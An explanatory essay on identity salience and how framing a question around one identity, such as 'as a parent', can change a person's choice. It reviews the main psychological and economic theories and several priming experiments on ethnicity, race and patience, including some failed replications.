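# Identity Salience and Choice: Which Self a Question Activates

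## Identities, salience and what a question can do

Most people think of themselves in several ways at once: as a parent, a nurse, a Catholic, someone who keeps promises. Research on identity salience examines whether bringing one of these descriptions to mind just before a decision changes what a person chooses. Psychologists and economists run the experiments, while philosophers and welfare economists debate what to make of a person whose answer changes with the description.

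Suppose someone with two young children is offered a better-paid job with longer hours and asks an AI assistant whether to take it. The assistant first asks what the user wants. It could ask this plainly, or it could ask what the user wants "as a parent", "as someone ambitious about your career" or "as someone who values health". The salary, the hours and the children are the same in all four cases. Yet the user might answer sincerely each time and be undecided when the question is plain, lean towards refusing as a parent, lean towards accepting as someone ambitious, and refuse as someone who values health because of lost sleep.

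### The basic terms

An identity is a description a person applies to themselves, such as a role, a group membership or a value they hold. Oyserman, Elmore and Smith (2012), in *Self, Self-Concept, and Identity*, give a similar definition based on traits, social relations, roles and memberships. They distinguish three kinds of identity. Role identities need a counterpart, as a parent needs a child. Social identities come with belonging to a group. Personal identities are traits that may feel separate from roles and group memberships. Parenthood is a role identity and career ambition is a personal one. Valuing health is also a personal identity, though it fits less well because many people value their health without seeing that as part of who they are.

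Under this definition, a category someone falls into becomes an identity only when they see themselves that way. The economist Daniel Zizzo observes in *Inducing Natural Group Identity* (2012) that having blue eyes puts him in the category of blue-eyed people but does not give that category any psychological meaning for him.

Identity salience is how strongly an identity is on a person's mind at the moment of choice. Identification is how much the person regards the identity as part of who they are, whether or not it is on their mind. A prime is a cue that raises the salience of an identity without giving a reason to choose either option. If the assistant asked for the children's names before asking the plain question about the job, the names would act as a prime for parenthood.

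An identity frame is more direct. Its wording asks a person to choose from the standpoint of one identity, as three of the assistant's four questions do. An ascription is a statement that the person has an identity or value. The same words can be both a frame and an ascription. "As a parent" ascribes an identity the user has already mentioned, while "as someone who values health" ascribes a value the user may never have mentioned. The user may share that value, doubt it, or let the ascription pass because objecting seems fussy.

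### How salience and identification come apart

Sellers, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Multidimensional Model of Racial Identity*, define the salience of race as its relevance to a person's self-concept in a particular situation. They define its centrality, which is close to identification, as the part race plays in how the person normally defines themselves across situations. They imagine two African American customers, each in a restaurant where everyone else is white. The setting brings race to mind for only one of them. When the service is poor, that customer may suspect racism, while the other is more likely to conclude that the waitress is unfriendly to everybody. Someone for whom race is central is more likely to notice such cues, so identification contributes to salience. But a strong enough situation can make race salient almost regardless of its centrality. Sellers and colleagues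 remark that nearly any African American sitting in a Ku Klux Klan meeting would have race in mind.

The reverse can happen with the job offer. A devoted parent who has spent an hour comparing pension schemes may not be thinking about the children at all. Identification as a parent is still high, but the parental identity is barely salient at that moment.

Researchers have often blurred this distinction. *Chronic and contextual identity salience* (2024), which introduces a questionnaire for measuring salience, reviews the competing definitions. Early identity theorists defined salience as the likelihood that someone will act out an identity in a given setting. This definition works tolerably for parents but badly for people who hide a stigmatised identity, since the effort of hiding it can keep it constantly in mind. Other researchers have measured "salience" by asking how important an identity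 is, which is a measure of identification. The questionnaire instead separates chronic salience, where a person thinks about the identity all the time, from contextual salience, where the person thinks about it only when something prompts them. The paper still predicted that scores would correlate strongly with existing scales of importance, particularly those that include questions about how often the identity comes to mind. Salience and importance therefore probably go together in most people, but they are distinct, and earlier studies that measured them separately found that they relate differently to mental health and to experiences of discrimination.

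The difference between salience and identification determines whom the wording of the assistant's question is likely to affect. A few words can change an identity's salience in seconds, whereas identification tends to shift over years or after a jolting experience. In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010) found that cueing an identity changed choices only among people who held that identity and identified with it. If that holds generally, "as a parent" should have little effect on a user who has children but doesn't see parenthood as an important part of who they are.

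### Five things the wording may do

The phrase "as a parent" can move the user's answer in at least five ways, and only one of them is salience.

A question can remind the user of a consideration. While thinking about money, for example, the user may have forgotten that the after-school club closes at six. That is an ordinary reason against working longer hours, and it would matter just as much to a childless uncle if he were the one picking up the child.

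A question can also give new information, even when it states no facts about the job. If an assistant asks about health, rather than anything else it could have raised, the user may think the assistant knows something about how such hours affect people. The user may then refuse the job because of that new belief.

People may also give the answer they think is expected. Most can guess what a good parent is supposed to say about longer hours. Experimenters call this a demand effect, which Zizzo (2010), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, defines as a change in behaviour due to cues about what behaviour is appropriate. The cause may be social, such as a wish to please, or purely cognitive, as when people faced with an unfamiliar task rely on whatever hints it contains.

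How much this matters is disputed, but the recent evidence is fairly reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson replicated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the treatment effects. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence and conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. But these findings mainly concern people who might distort their behaviour to confirm a researcher's hypothesis, so they are rather weak evidence about the user with the job offer, who has no hypothesis to confirm. That user came for advice and may infer from "as someone who values health" which answer their adviser would think sensible.

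The wording of a question can assert something about the user. If the user doesn't object to being described as "someone who values health", accepting the job looks inconsistent with that description, and they may refuse it to stay consistent. The description may also be wrong, or true but of little importance to them. Sellers and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist William Cross, warn that researchers who infer people's racial identity from their racial classification miss how much the meaning of race varies among people with the same classification, and so misjudge how identity relates to behaviour. An assistant makes the same kind of inference when it hears that a user has two children and concludes that they see themselves as a parent first.

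The remaining explanation is salience. The user's answer changes because parenthood is more on their mind than it was, not because they learned something new, recalled a forgotten fact, detected a preferred answer or heard a claim about themselves.

### Isolating salience in an experiment

Suppose 100 users hear the plain question and 40 refuse the job, while another 100 hear it with "as someone who values health" added and 55 refuse. The 15-point gap could come entirely from the reminder, from the hint about the expected answer, or from any mixture of the five causes. To attribute the gap to salience, an experimenter has to hold the other four fixed.

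In this case that would mean giving everyone the same facts about the offer, including any health risks, and the same list of things to consider, including sleep and the school run. Then, in a seemingly unrelated task, half the participants would describe a day with their children and the other half would describe the furniture in a room they know. Everyone would finish with the plain question, which neither hints at an answer nor describes the person. Even this design may not keep the considerations exactly the same for both groups, because someone writing about a day with their children may remember a problem that the list left out.

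Studies often combine these effects, sometimes for good practical reasons. Zeng (2021), in *A Relational Identity-Based Solution to Group Polarization*, recruited 237 American parents for an experiment on attitudes to COVID-19. Everyone read the same mock news article about the virus. One group first answered two open-ended questions about their experience of parenthood, and after the article they saw a short message with a parental cue. The control group wrote about something unrelated and saw no such message. Zeng expected, plausibly, that making the parental identity salient would also make parents' concerns about their children's health salient. The design therefore tests the identity's salience and a reminder of children's health together. Their combined effect may be all that matters to someone planning a public health campaign, but the design cannot show that the identity had any effect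 beyond that of a sentence about children's health.

Reminders are the hardest of the four to separate from identity salience, because an identity consists partly of considerations. In a weighting model, a reminder supplies a consideration and salience gives it more weight. In the theory of identity-based motivation, people favour whatever feels right for the identity they have in mind. Both accounts imply a difference to look for between reminders and salience, though it may be small.

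A comparison group of people who lack the identity can help rule out demand effects. *Swiss identity smells like chocolate* cued Swiss national identity and asked participants to rate the intensity of a chocolate smell. The cue changed the ratings of Swiss participants but not those of non-Swiss participants, which the paper interprets as a sign that demand alone did not explain the effect. This check is sensible but incomplete, because non-Swiss participants could have noticed a hint about how a Swiss person ought to respond and felt no pressure to follow it.

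Zizzo's more basic objection is that if identities matter for economic behaviour, researchers should not need a prime to find the difference. The prime may be strengthening an identity that was weak before, or creating one that did not exist. If so, an experiment shows what priming can do but not much about how people ordinarily decide. He would want to see the predicted kind of effect without the prime.

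The psychologist Eldar Shafir had already offered something like a reply in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (2003), arguing that salience outside the laboratory is far from random. Generals decide in settings that remind them of their military identity, and investors decide surrounded by talk of money. On this view, a prime stands in for the office or the barracks. This is a fair answer where such a setting exists, but it is less convincing for "as someone who values health", because the user's surroundings may never have brought that description to mind before the assistant used it.

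An experiment that avoids all of these problems still leaves open which part of the identity affected behaviour. van Hoorn (2017), in *The Use of Identity Primes to Explain Behavioral Differences Between Groups*, sets two conditions for identifying that part: the prime must raise the salience of the trait the researcher has in mind, and it must not raise the salience of any other. A cue to Asian identity among students in the United States might bring to mind Asian culture or the group's social status, and either could affect how much risk they take. van Hoorn acknowledges that the conditions are hard to meet. They are needed because, for example, thinking of oneself as a parent can mean thinking about bedtime, which favours refusing the job, or about the mortgage, which favours taking it.

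### What "which self" means

Some of the talk of "selves" in this field is a modelling device. Economists who study self-control often describe a person as a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, point out that such models raise the question of which self has authority over the others. They argue that answering it requires first establishing what makes someone the same individual over time. If John today and John next year were two people, choosing between their preferences would be more like settling a dispute than finding out what John wants.

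That worry has some force across decades, but very little across four wordings of a question. Urminsky and Bartels distinguish numerical identity, being one and the same person, from qualitative identity, how similar a person is at two points in time. Both differ from identity in the sense of a description such as "parent". The user who answers as a parent and the user who answers as an ambitious professional are numerically one person. They are also qualitatively almost the same, with the same memories and the same children, and differ mainly in what is most on their mind.

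The question of which self answers is therefore a question of which of one person's identities carries the most weight at that moment. Oyserman and colleagues allow that a person has several "me's", or at least several facets to each, but they prefer to describe these as different ways of structuring a self-concept rather than as multiple selves. They add that people construct their identities in the moment, in response to the situation, while feeling that they have a stable core. If they are right, the user works out an answer about the job with parenthood in mind, rather than reporting a verdict that a parental self had already reached. The same person will live with the consequences of taking the job, whichever identity was salient when they took it.

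The first question is whether the effect is real. A frame-dependent choice is a choice between the same options that changes with the identity frame. The evidence has to show how often such changes occur, how large they are, and how much of any change is due to salience once the other four explanations have been ruled out. There is reason for caution because many findings about social priming, the wider family to which identity primes belong, have proved difficult to replicate. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* notes this difficulty and reports three replications of priming studies.

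The other question is whether any frame is privileged, meaning that its answer reflects what the person wants better than the other frames' answers do. Shafir holds that a choice should reflect "the wishes of the self as a whole" and not depend on which identity happens to be salient. Few would disagree, but this principle does not establish which of the assistant's four questions comes closest to the whole self. Even with the plain question, which seems the obvious candidate, a user who reads it at work with a manager in the next room may already be answering as a professional.

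## Theories of how a salient identity changes a choice

Suppose the words "as a parent" change the user's answer about the job by bringing parenthood to mind. That still doesn't explain how a thought about being a parent becomes a decision about working hours. The oldest theory below is that people move towards what they think their group does. Later theories hold that people choose what feels natural for someone like them, or what lets them think well of themselves afterwards. These theories often predict the same answer about the job, which makes them hard to test against each other, but they differ on who should respond most to a cue and when a cue should have no effect. Another possible explanation, which competes with all of them, is that the user simply worked out what the assistant was asking about.

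### Self-categorization theory

The psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed self-categorization theory in the 1980s, in works such as Turner's *Social Categorization and Self-Concept* (1985). They held that people can think of themselves as individuals, as members of a group or as human beings. When they think of themselves as group members, they see themselves less as distinct individuals and more as interchangeable examples of the group. Their behaviour then moves towards the category norm, the choice they believe others expect from people in that group or role.

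A category becomes salient through accessibility and fit, as Spears (2021) explains in *Social Influence and Group Identity*. Accessibility is a person's readiness to use the category, which depends on their history and on how much they identify with it. Fit is how well the category matches the situation. It requires people to differ along group lines, and in the ways one would expect of those groups. Spears describes an experiment by Lea and colleagues in which changing the discussion topic changed which identity mattered. Each group had a British man and woman and a Dutch man and woman. Opinions moved apart by nationality when the groups discussed whether British food is bad, and by gender when they discussed whether television should show more sport.

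According to the theory, a group's norm is its most typical position, the one that best combines closeness to other members with distance from a relevant out-group, so it can differ from the group's average. A standard measure of typicality divides a position's average distance from the out-group by its average distance from the other members. Suppose three parents would accept 2, 4 and 6 extra hours a week. If their childless colleagues would all accept 10, the ratios are about 2.7, 3 and 1.3, so the parent at 4 hours is the most typical. If the colleagues would all accept only 7, the ratios are about 1.7, 1.5 and 0.3, and the parent at 2 hours becomes the most typical, so the norm moves away from the colleagues even though no parent has changed their mind.

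On this theory the change in behaviour is sincere. Earlier psychologists had mostly assumed that people yield to group pressure to win approval. Turner argued that people also trust fellow members to know what is right for people like them, so the user who refuses the job as a parent comes to believe that refusing is right. One way to test this is to make people anonymous, since conformity for approval should weaken when nobody can see who is speaking. Spears reviews considerable evidence from online discussions that anonymity strengthens a group's influence, provided that the group identity is already salient. In a 1990 experiment, anonymous groups moved furthest towards the group norm when the group identity was salient, and moved away from it when individual identity was salient.

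Spears calls identification the key moderator, meaning that people who identify strongly with a group conform more to its norms. But strong identifiers sometimes reject a norm because they think it harms the group, an exception the psychologist Dominic Packer has studied. For example, a devoted parent might take the job for the children's sake if they believe that the ideal of always being at home keeps families poor.

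The theory applies better to "as a parent" than to "as someone who values health". Parents are a recognisable group with fairly well-known expectations. People who value health have no obvious out-group, because hardly anyone claims not to value it. Spears allows that shared opinions can form the basis of a group, so a runner in a running club may well have a norm to follow, but someone who only wants to avoid illness probably has a much vaguer one.

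### Identity-based motivation

The psychologist Daphna Oyserman's theory starts from the idea that people construct their identities in the moment. In *Identity-Based Motivation*, Oyserman (2015) calls this dynamic construction and applies it both to which identity comes to mind and to what that identity means. In an experiment she ran with Kristen Elmore, schoolchildren interpreted accurate graphs about adults in their state. Boys who saw that men earn more than women then described more academic and career-related futures for themselves than the other boys did, because the graph had changed what being a boy seemed to imply about school.

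Oyserman also cites a study in which British students made healthier plans when they compared themselves, as British people, with Americans, whom they saw as unhealthy, than with the Japanese, whom they saw as healthy. Self-categorization theory, though it uses different terms, explains this result equally well, because it predicts that a group's norm shifts away from whichever group its members compare themselves with.

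Oyserman argues that once an identity is on people's minds, they are ready to do whatever seems to fit it, which she calls action-readiness. What fits depends on the options in front of them, so it need not be a fixed rule of the group. One parent may feel that turning down a job offer is what a parent should do, while another with overdue rent may feel the same about accepting it.

Her most distinctive claim is that people tend to take difficulty as a sign that an action is important when the action seems to fit their identity, and as a sign that it is pointless and "not for people like me" when it doesn't. For example, the user may find it hard to plan the school run around the new hours. If they are thinking about their career, they may see the difficulty as part of doing something worthwhile. If they are thinking about their children, the same difficulty may lead them to decide that people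 with young families don't take jobs like this.

In *Identity-Based Motivation and the Motivational Consequences of Difficulty*, Oyserman reviews experiments that changed how people interpreted difficulty. One group of eighth-graders read and rated four statements that presented difficulty as a sign that a task matters, while another group rated four that presented it as a sign that the task may be impossible. The first group did better on a standardised test. These experiments support the link between difficulty and effort, but because they manipulated the interpretation of difficulty directly, they are weaker evidence that a phrase such as "as a parent" would change that interpretation. Oyserman acknowledges in her 2015 article that much of the research on the theory comes from her and her students.

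Oyserman argues that an identity that comes to mind affects action only if it also seems relevant to what the person can do now. The fullest case for this is in Oyserman and Horowitz (2023), *From possible selves and future selves to current action*, a review of 170 studies of how people's thoughts about their future selves affect what they do. In nine sets of experiments, researchers prompted some participants, but not others, to think about their future selves. This increased future-focused action in all six sets that measured an immediate effect, but in only one of the three that looked for a lasting effect.

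Even the six successes are ambiguous, because most of the experiments compared people thinking about their future selves with people thinking about their present selves, or about some other person or topic. A difference could arise because thinking about the future encourages saving, for example, or because thinking about the present discourages it. Oyserman and Horowitz conclude that having an identity in mind is necessary but not sufficient, and that unmeasured differences in relevance probably explain why results vary.

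That conclusion is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can say the identity felt relevant whenever a cue works and perhaps didn't whenever it fails. To test the theory properly, they would have to measure or manipulate relevance before they know how the choices turned out.

### The weighting model

Economists have turned the idea of a pull towards a norm into a formula. Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2007), in *Social Identity and Preferences*, start from self-categorization theory and assume that a person chooses an action x to maximise

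U = −(1 − w(s))(x − x0)² − w(s)(x − xC)²

In the job example, x is the number of extra hours the user would choose to work each week. The other symbols are:

- x0, the action the person would prefer if identity played no part.
- C, the social category, such as parents, and xC, the action that the category's norm prescribes.
- s, the strength of the person's attachment to the category at that moment, which is zero or more.
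- w(s), the weight that the category gets in the decision. It lies between 0 and 1, equals 0 when s is 0, and rises as s rises.

Each squared term is a penalty. The user loses something by departing from their own preferred hours, loses something by departing from the norm, and loses disproportionately more as either gap grows. To find the best compromise, set the derivative of U with respect to x to zero:

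−2(1 − w(s))(x − x0) − 2w(s)(x − xC) = 0

Solving for x gives the person's choice, x*:

x* = (1 − w(s))x0 + w(s)xC

In one model, a person's choice is a weighted average of what they would want without the identity and what the identity's norm prescribes. Suppose someone deciding how many extra hours to work would choose 10 if identity played no part, but thinks a good parent would work 2 and an ambitious professional would work 16. With a weight of 0.25 on the parent norm, the answer is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 hours. If the words "as a parent" raise the weight to 0.5, the answer falls to 6. If the question invokes the professional identity instead, the same increase in weight raises the answer from 11.5 to 13.

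The parent frame moves the answer by 2 hours and the professional frame by 1.5, although the weight rises equally in both, because the parent norm is further from 10. A norm of exactly 10 would produce no change, however strongly the user felt about the identity. The parent frame can even raise the answer. A user who would otherwise choose no extra hours is below the parent norm of 2, so the frame would move them up from half an hour to one hour.

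Real offers rarely let people choose their hours. If this job offered only 14 extra hours or none, the user would accept the 14 whenever x* was above 7, because x* would then be closer to 14 than to 0. The parent frame lowers x* from 8 to 6, so the user refuses an offer they would otherwise have accepted. The professional frame raises x* from 11.5 to 13, so the user accepts with or without it. An experiment that recorded only acceptances and refusals would detect the effect of the parent frame but miss that of the professional frame.

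It is natural to expect a cue to have the largest effect on people who identify most strongly, but in this model that need not be so. For a small prime that raises s by an amount ε, the change in the choice is roughly

ε × w′(s) × (xC − x0)

where w′(s) is how fast the weight rises at the person's usual level of attachment. That rate can go up or down as attachment grows. Because the weight can never exceed 1, a devoted parent may have little room left: a prime that raises their weight from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces their hours by only 0.4. A lukewarm parent whose weight goes from 0.2 to 0.4 would cut 1.6 hours. But the curve could also start out flat, so that the prime barely registers with the lukewarm parent and moves a more committed one a good deal. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that comparing the responses of strong and weak identifiers doesn't test whether the theory is true.

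They add in passing that people may identify less with a category when its norm is far from their own tastes. If so, strong identifiers' tastes are also closer to the norm to begin with, so a prime can move their choices less. This is consistent with Spears, who is concerned with how closely people conform rather than how much a prime shifts their choices. In the model, stronger attachment does bring choices closer to the norm. The model is therefore compatible with LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk's finding that cues affected only people who identified with the identity, but does not require it.

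The model's most questionable assumption is that s represents both identification and salience. A person's identification sets the usual level of s, and a prime raises it briefly. This lets Benjamin and colleagues treat the effect of a few laboratory questions as a guide to that of a stronger lifelong identity. But a parent may learn over the years which expectations to ignore, and a brief reminder can't replace that experience. The formula also contains only one category, so it doesn't determine what happens when thinking about parenthood makes someone stop thinking about their career. And calling x0 the preference without identity doesn't establish that it is what the user really wants.

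### Self-image models

The weighting model assumes that people know how much an identity matters to them. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have developed models without that assumption since 2002, and *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews the resulting literature. In these models, an identity is a set of beliefs about oneself, including one's traits, values and ties to other people. People are unsure what is true of them and would like to hold favorable beliefs.

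Most parents don't know exactly how much they would give up for their children. When the user decides about the job, they have some sense of their reasons. A few years later those reasons have faded, and they remember only whether they took the job. They will then judge themselves by the decision, much as an outsider would. This gives them another reason to refuse now, because a refusal will be evidence that they put their children first. Economists call this self-signalling. It depends on forgetting, because someone who could always recall their motives perfectly would learn nothing about themselves from their own actions.

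Salience makes the self-image count for more. In Bénabou and Henkel's simplest version, the value of a self-image is its salience multiplied by a quantity that rises as the person's belief about themselves improves. Suppose that refusing the job would leave the user 80% sure of being a devoted parent, that accepting would leave them 40% sure, and that the job is worth 3 units of satisfaction to them apart from its effect on this self-image. If the salience of parenthood is 5, refusing gains them 5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 2 units of self-image, so they take the job. If the assistant's wording raises salience to 10, refusing gains them 4 units, so they turn it down.

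A parent with little doubt about their devotion would take the job whether salience is low or high. If they would be 95% sure of their devotion after refusing and 90% sure after accepting, refusing gains them only half a unit even with salience at 10. Reminders should therefore matter most to people with weak self-knowledge. Bénabou and Henkel observe that adolescents, recent converts and recent immigrants, whose identities are often the least secure, are often the most zealous in affirming them. The effect should still disappear for people who don't care about the identity, however uncertain they are. It should be strongest in someone who very much wants to be a devoted parent and suspects that they aren't one.

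People can also protect a self-image by avoiding thoughts that might threaten it. Bénabou and Henkel cite the psychological theory of self-awareness, which holds that attention to the self makes people try harder to meet their own standards, or turn their attention elsewhere if meeting them is too hard. A user asked "as a parent" might therefore refuse the job or change the subject. They may also find it distasteful to calculate what an evening with their children is worth in salary, since a devoted parent presumably wouldn't do so. The formula of Benjamin and colleagues doesn't include this kind of avoidance, because in it a person always chooses some x.

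There is good evidence that people avoid information in this way. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking the $5 would raise a stranger's payment from $1 to $5, 74% took it. When the stranger's payments were hidden but a free click would reveal them, only 56% clicked, and most of the others took the $6. Only 32 people were offered the click, but a later meta-analysis of 22 studies with 6,531 participants found that 40% avoided such information on average.

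Self-image seems to be only part of the reason, though. Exley and Kessler changed the game so that a third person received the money that had gone to the chooser. Nobody's generosity was at stake, yet many participants still didn't click. Exley and Kessler estimated that self-image explained between 19% and 34% of the avoidance, with the rest due to other causes such as inattention. These experiments are also about generosity with small sums, so they are better evidence that the motive exists than that it explains how people respond to the words "as a parent".

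### Working out what the question means

When people answer a question, they also consider why it was worded that way. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners normally assume that what a speaker says is relevant, and use that assumption to work out what the speaker means. If an assistant asks a user "as a parent, would you take the job?" instead of just "would you take the job?", the user would normally assume that the extra words serve some purpose.

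The user may think the assistant is asking how well the job fits the children's needs. "As a parent, no" would then mean that those needs count against the job, not that the user has decided to refuse it. The user could add "as a professional, yes" without changing their mind, just as someone can say that a flat is good for the commute and bad for the budget. On this reading, the user has answered two different questions, so there is no frame-dependent choice.

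Alternatively, the user may take the wording as new information about the job, such as a hint that parents tend to regret this sort of move. That information may change the decision itself, even if the user gives parenthood no more weight than before.

This explanation is hard to separate from Oyserman's. She writes that people use the "implicit demands" of a situation to make sense of whatever comes to mind, and in her theory an identity affects action only if it seems relevant. The phrase "as a parent" brings parenthood to mind and suggests that it is relevant to the job. A photograph of the children on the user's desk only brings it to mind. Both explanations therefore predict that an identity frame will usually have a larger effect than a prime, so an experiment that found this wouldn't favour either of them.

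### What would tell the accounts apart

To test the conversational explanation, experimenters could tell participants that a computer had picked the identity in the question at random, so they could infer nothing from the choice of "parent". They could also ask afterwards for an overall decision, so that nobody mistakes a report on the children's needs for a final answer. If the effect persisted after both changes, that would be evidence against the conversational explanation. If it shrank or disappeared, however, that would not confirm the explanation, because telling people that the identity is random could also make it feel irrelevant, and Oyserman's theory would then predict a smaller effect too.

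The spread of people's answers may be more informative than the average, because a pull towards a shared norm should bring the answers closer together. With a parent norm of 2 hours, two users whose own preferences are 6 and 14 hours would answer 5 and 11 if the norm had a weight of 0.25, and 4 and 8 if it had a weight of 0.5. The gap between them would shrink from 6 hours to 4. If the wording had instead alerted both to the same drawback of long hours, each might cut 2 hours, leaving the gap unchanged. People who start below the norm provide the sharpest test, because under the weighting model they should increase their hours. Someone who only took the question as a hint that children need time at home would have no reason to do that. The test assumes that participants agree about the norm, which researchers would need to check.

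Self-image models predict that a cue will have less effect on people who already feel secure in the identity. Researchers could strengthen that security by asking some parents, well before the experiment, to recall many things they have done for their children. Closer to the experiment, the exercise would itself act as a prime. Comparing confident parents with doubtful ones would be less convincing, because doubtful parents might respond more strongly out of fear of rejection. Spears notes that people on the margins of a group, especially those who identify strongly with it, sometimes conform more than anyone for this reason. Keeping decisions private would help to separate this fear from concern for self-image, since it should matter less when nobody will learn of the decision, but people can still disappoint themselves.

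The best way to test for identity-based motivation is to vary difficulty. An experiment could cue either parenthood or career, then make planning the new routine easy for half of each group and hard for the other half. On Oyserman's account, the difficulty should discourage people thinking about their children and might even encourage those thinking about their careers. The weighting model has no term for how hard a decision feels, so it does not predict that reversal.

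In many studies, researchers attempt none of this and instead use a prime to find out a group's norm. Benjamin and colleagues do this openly. They take self-categorization theory as given, cue an identity whose norm is unknown, and infer from the direction of the change whether that norm, xC, lies above or below x0. In support, they note that an ethnicity cue changed the choices of Asian-American students but not those of white students, which counts against any influence common to both groups. This comparison has the same weakness as the one in the Swiss chocolate study, because questions about the languages a student's family speaks may suggest different things to students from different backgrounds.

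van Hoorn's objection, that a prime may bring several traits of a group to mind at once, applies even if salience is the whole explanation. He adapts his conditions for a clean prime from the rules for instrumental variables, which economists use to isolate one cause by finding something that affects the outcome only through that cause. He accepts that a simple prime is enough to show that belonging to a group can affect behaviour, but a norm is only one of the features that could be responsible. Parents who choose fewer hours after a cue may be following an expectation about good parents, or the cue may have reminded them how tired they are.

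The theory also becomes circular if researchers infer the norm from the response. They could then explain an increase in hours by a norm of working more and a decrease by a norm of working less, so no result could count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the norm separately, for example by asking a different sample of parents what most parents would expect of someone with this offer. Suppose those parents said 12 extra hours, because a parent ought to provide. If the cue still moved people who had wanted 10 hours down to 8, a pull towards the norm could not explain the change.

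## Laboratory experiments that cue an identity before a choice

In most experiments on identity salience, participants answer a few questions and then make a seemingly unrelated decision. Some participants, assigned at random, get questions that touch on one of their identities. Because the assignment is random, if the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the questions caused the difference. Researchers have run such experiments with students, prisoners and bank employees, and have often found that the identity questions changed what people chose. But some of the samples were small, and researchers who repeated two of the best-known studies did not get the same result.

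### Ethnicity and patience

Benjamin and colleagues ran their first experiment with 71 Asian-American and 66 white undergraduates at Harvard. Half the students answered questions about the languages their families spoke and how many generations had lived in the United States. The other half answered questions about the college meal plan and cable television. All the students then made 46 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum a week later, such as $3 today or an amount between $3.05 and $7 next week, and 18 choices between a guaranteed $4 and a chance of winning $8. The experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it by cheque, post-dated if the payment was due later.

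Asian-American students took the earlier payment in 26% of their choices (about 12 out of 46) without the ethnic cue and in 13% (about 6) with it. A drop this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.001), but its true size is uncertain. If the two groups were equal in size, the spread of their answers implies a 95% confidence interval for the drop of roughly 6 to 22 percentage points.

Economists usually measure impatience by the lowest interest rate at which a person will agree to wait. When students could take $3 immediately, the median rate was 8.8% a week without the cue and 2.1% with it. The typical student wanted about $3.28 next week in place of $3 now without the cue, and about $3.07 with it.

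The students can't be applying these rates to their savings. Someone who required 8.8% a week would want about $290 in a year for giving up $3 today, and even at 2.1% a week they would want about $9. With such small sums, the bother of keeping a post-dated cheque may matter more than the interest. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the direction of the effect than about how much an ethnic cue would change someone's pension contributions.

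White students became slightly less patient after the family questions, though not significantly so. The effects on White and Asian-American students differed by about 20 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The questions barely changed either group's gambling choices. If they had simply made Asian-American students more cautious, those students would probably have gambled less too.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that Asian-American identity includes a norm of patience. Without the cue, the Asian-American students were a little less patient than the white students, so simply comparing the two groups would have suggested the opposite. But the researchers did not ask the students what they thought other Asian Americans would do or approve of. The questions about family history might also have reminded students of parents who went without things to pay for their education, which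 could encourage patience without making them think about Asian Americans as a group.

Most other researchers haven't measured the norm either. *Priming in Economics* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2016), a review of experiments with paid decisions, cites one exception. In that study, on political identity and redistribution, Chang and colleagues found evidence that the cue worked through people's ideas of what their group expects.

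The questions about family language came from an earlier experiment on mathematics. Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady found in 1999, as Shafir recounts, that Asian-American women did better on a maths test after a survey about their ethnicity than after one about their gender. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* repeated this test. Participants who knew the stereotypes about both Asians and women averaged 4.83 correct answers after the ethnic cue, 4.30 after the gender cue and 5.19 after neither. The differences were not significant, and the group without a cue did best, which fits poorly with the original account. The estimate is imprecise, however, and the confidence interval for the gap between the two cues includes both no effect and a fairly large one. The experiment also measured maths scores rather than choices. Still, the retest gives no further reason to believe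 that a few questions about family background strongly influence behaviour.

### Race, gender and a failed replication

For their second experiment, Benjamin and colleagues recruited 280 students at Temple University and 231 at the University of Michigan. One group stated their race and gave their opinion on having roommates of the same or a different race. A second group stated their gender and gave their opinion on mixed and single-sex dormitory floors. The control group answered questions about living on or off campus. Everyone then made 24 choices between $10 sooner and a larger sum a week later, and also chose between safe payments and gambles.

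Some writers had attributed lower saving among black Americans to a norm of impatience. If they were right, thinking about race should have made black students less patient. Benjamin and colleagues analysed black students separately if they or a parent had been born abroad, because recent immigrants might have a different norm. The table gives the percentage of choices in which each group took the earlier payment, with the Harvard results for comparison.

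| Group | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian-American (Harvard) | Ethnicity | 26.4 | 12.6 | 0.001 |
| White (Harvard) | Ethnicity | 20.9 | 27.1 | 0.16 |
| Black, non-immigrant | Race | 63.6 | 50.5 | 0.14 |
| Black, immigrant | Race | 52.3 | 48.9 | 0.66 |
| White | Race | 41.5 | 40.1 | 0.70 |
| Men | Gender | 46.5 | 49.2 | 0.73 |
| Women | Gender | 36.1 | 40.3 | 0.46 |

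None of the differences in the second experiment is statistically significant. The drop among non-immigrant black students is almost as large as the one among Asian Americans at Harvard, but the black students' answers varied more, which makes the estimate less precise.

In a regression that accounted for the sums on offer, the cue did have a significant effect on this group, in the opposite direction to the one those writers would have expected. The regression implies that, for Temple students choosing between $10 now and more in a week, the median student wanted about $12.60 to wait without the cue and about $11.15 with it. Cohn and Maréchal nevertheless say in their summary that the experiment found no significant influence of the racial cue, which fits the simple percentages but not the regression.

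The regression result warrants caution. It was strong at Michigan but weak at Temple, where a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.35). The response of non-immigrant black students also did not differ significantly, at the 5% level, from that of white students or immigrant black students. The result was the only significant one among ten main estimates, which covered patience and risk-taking in five groups. If no cue had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one result significant at the 1% level about 10% of the time.

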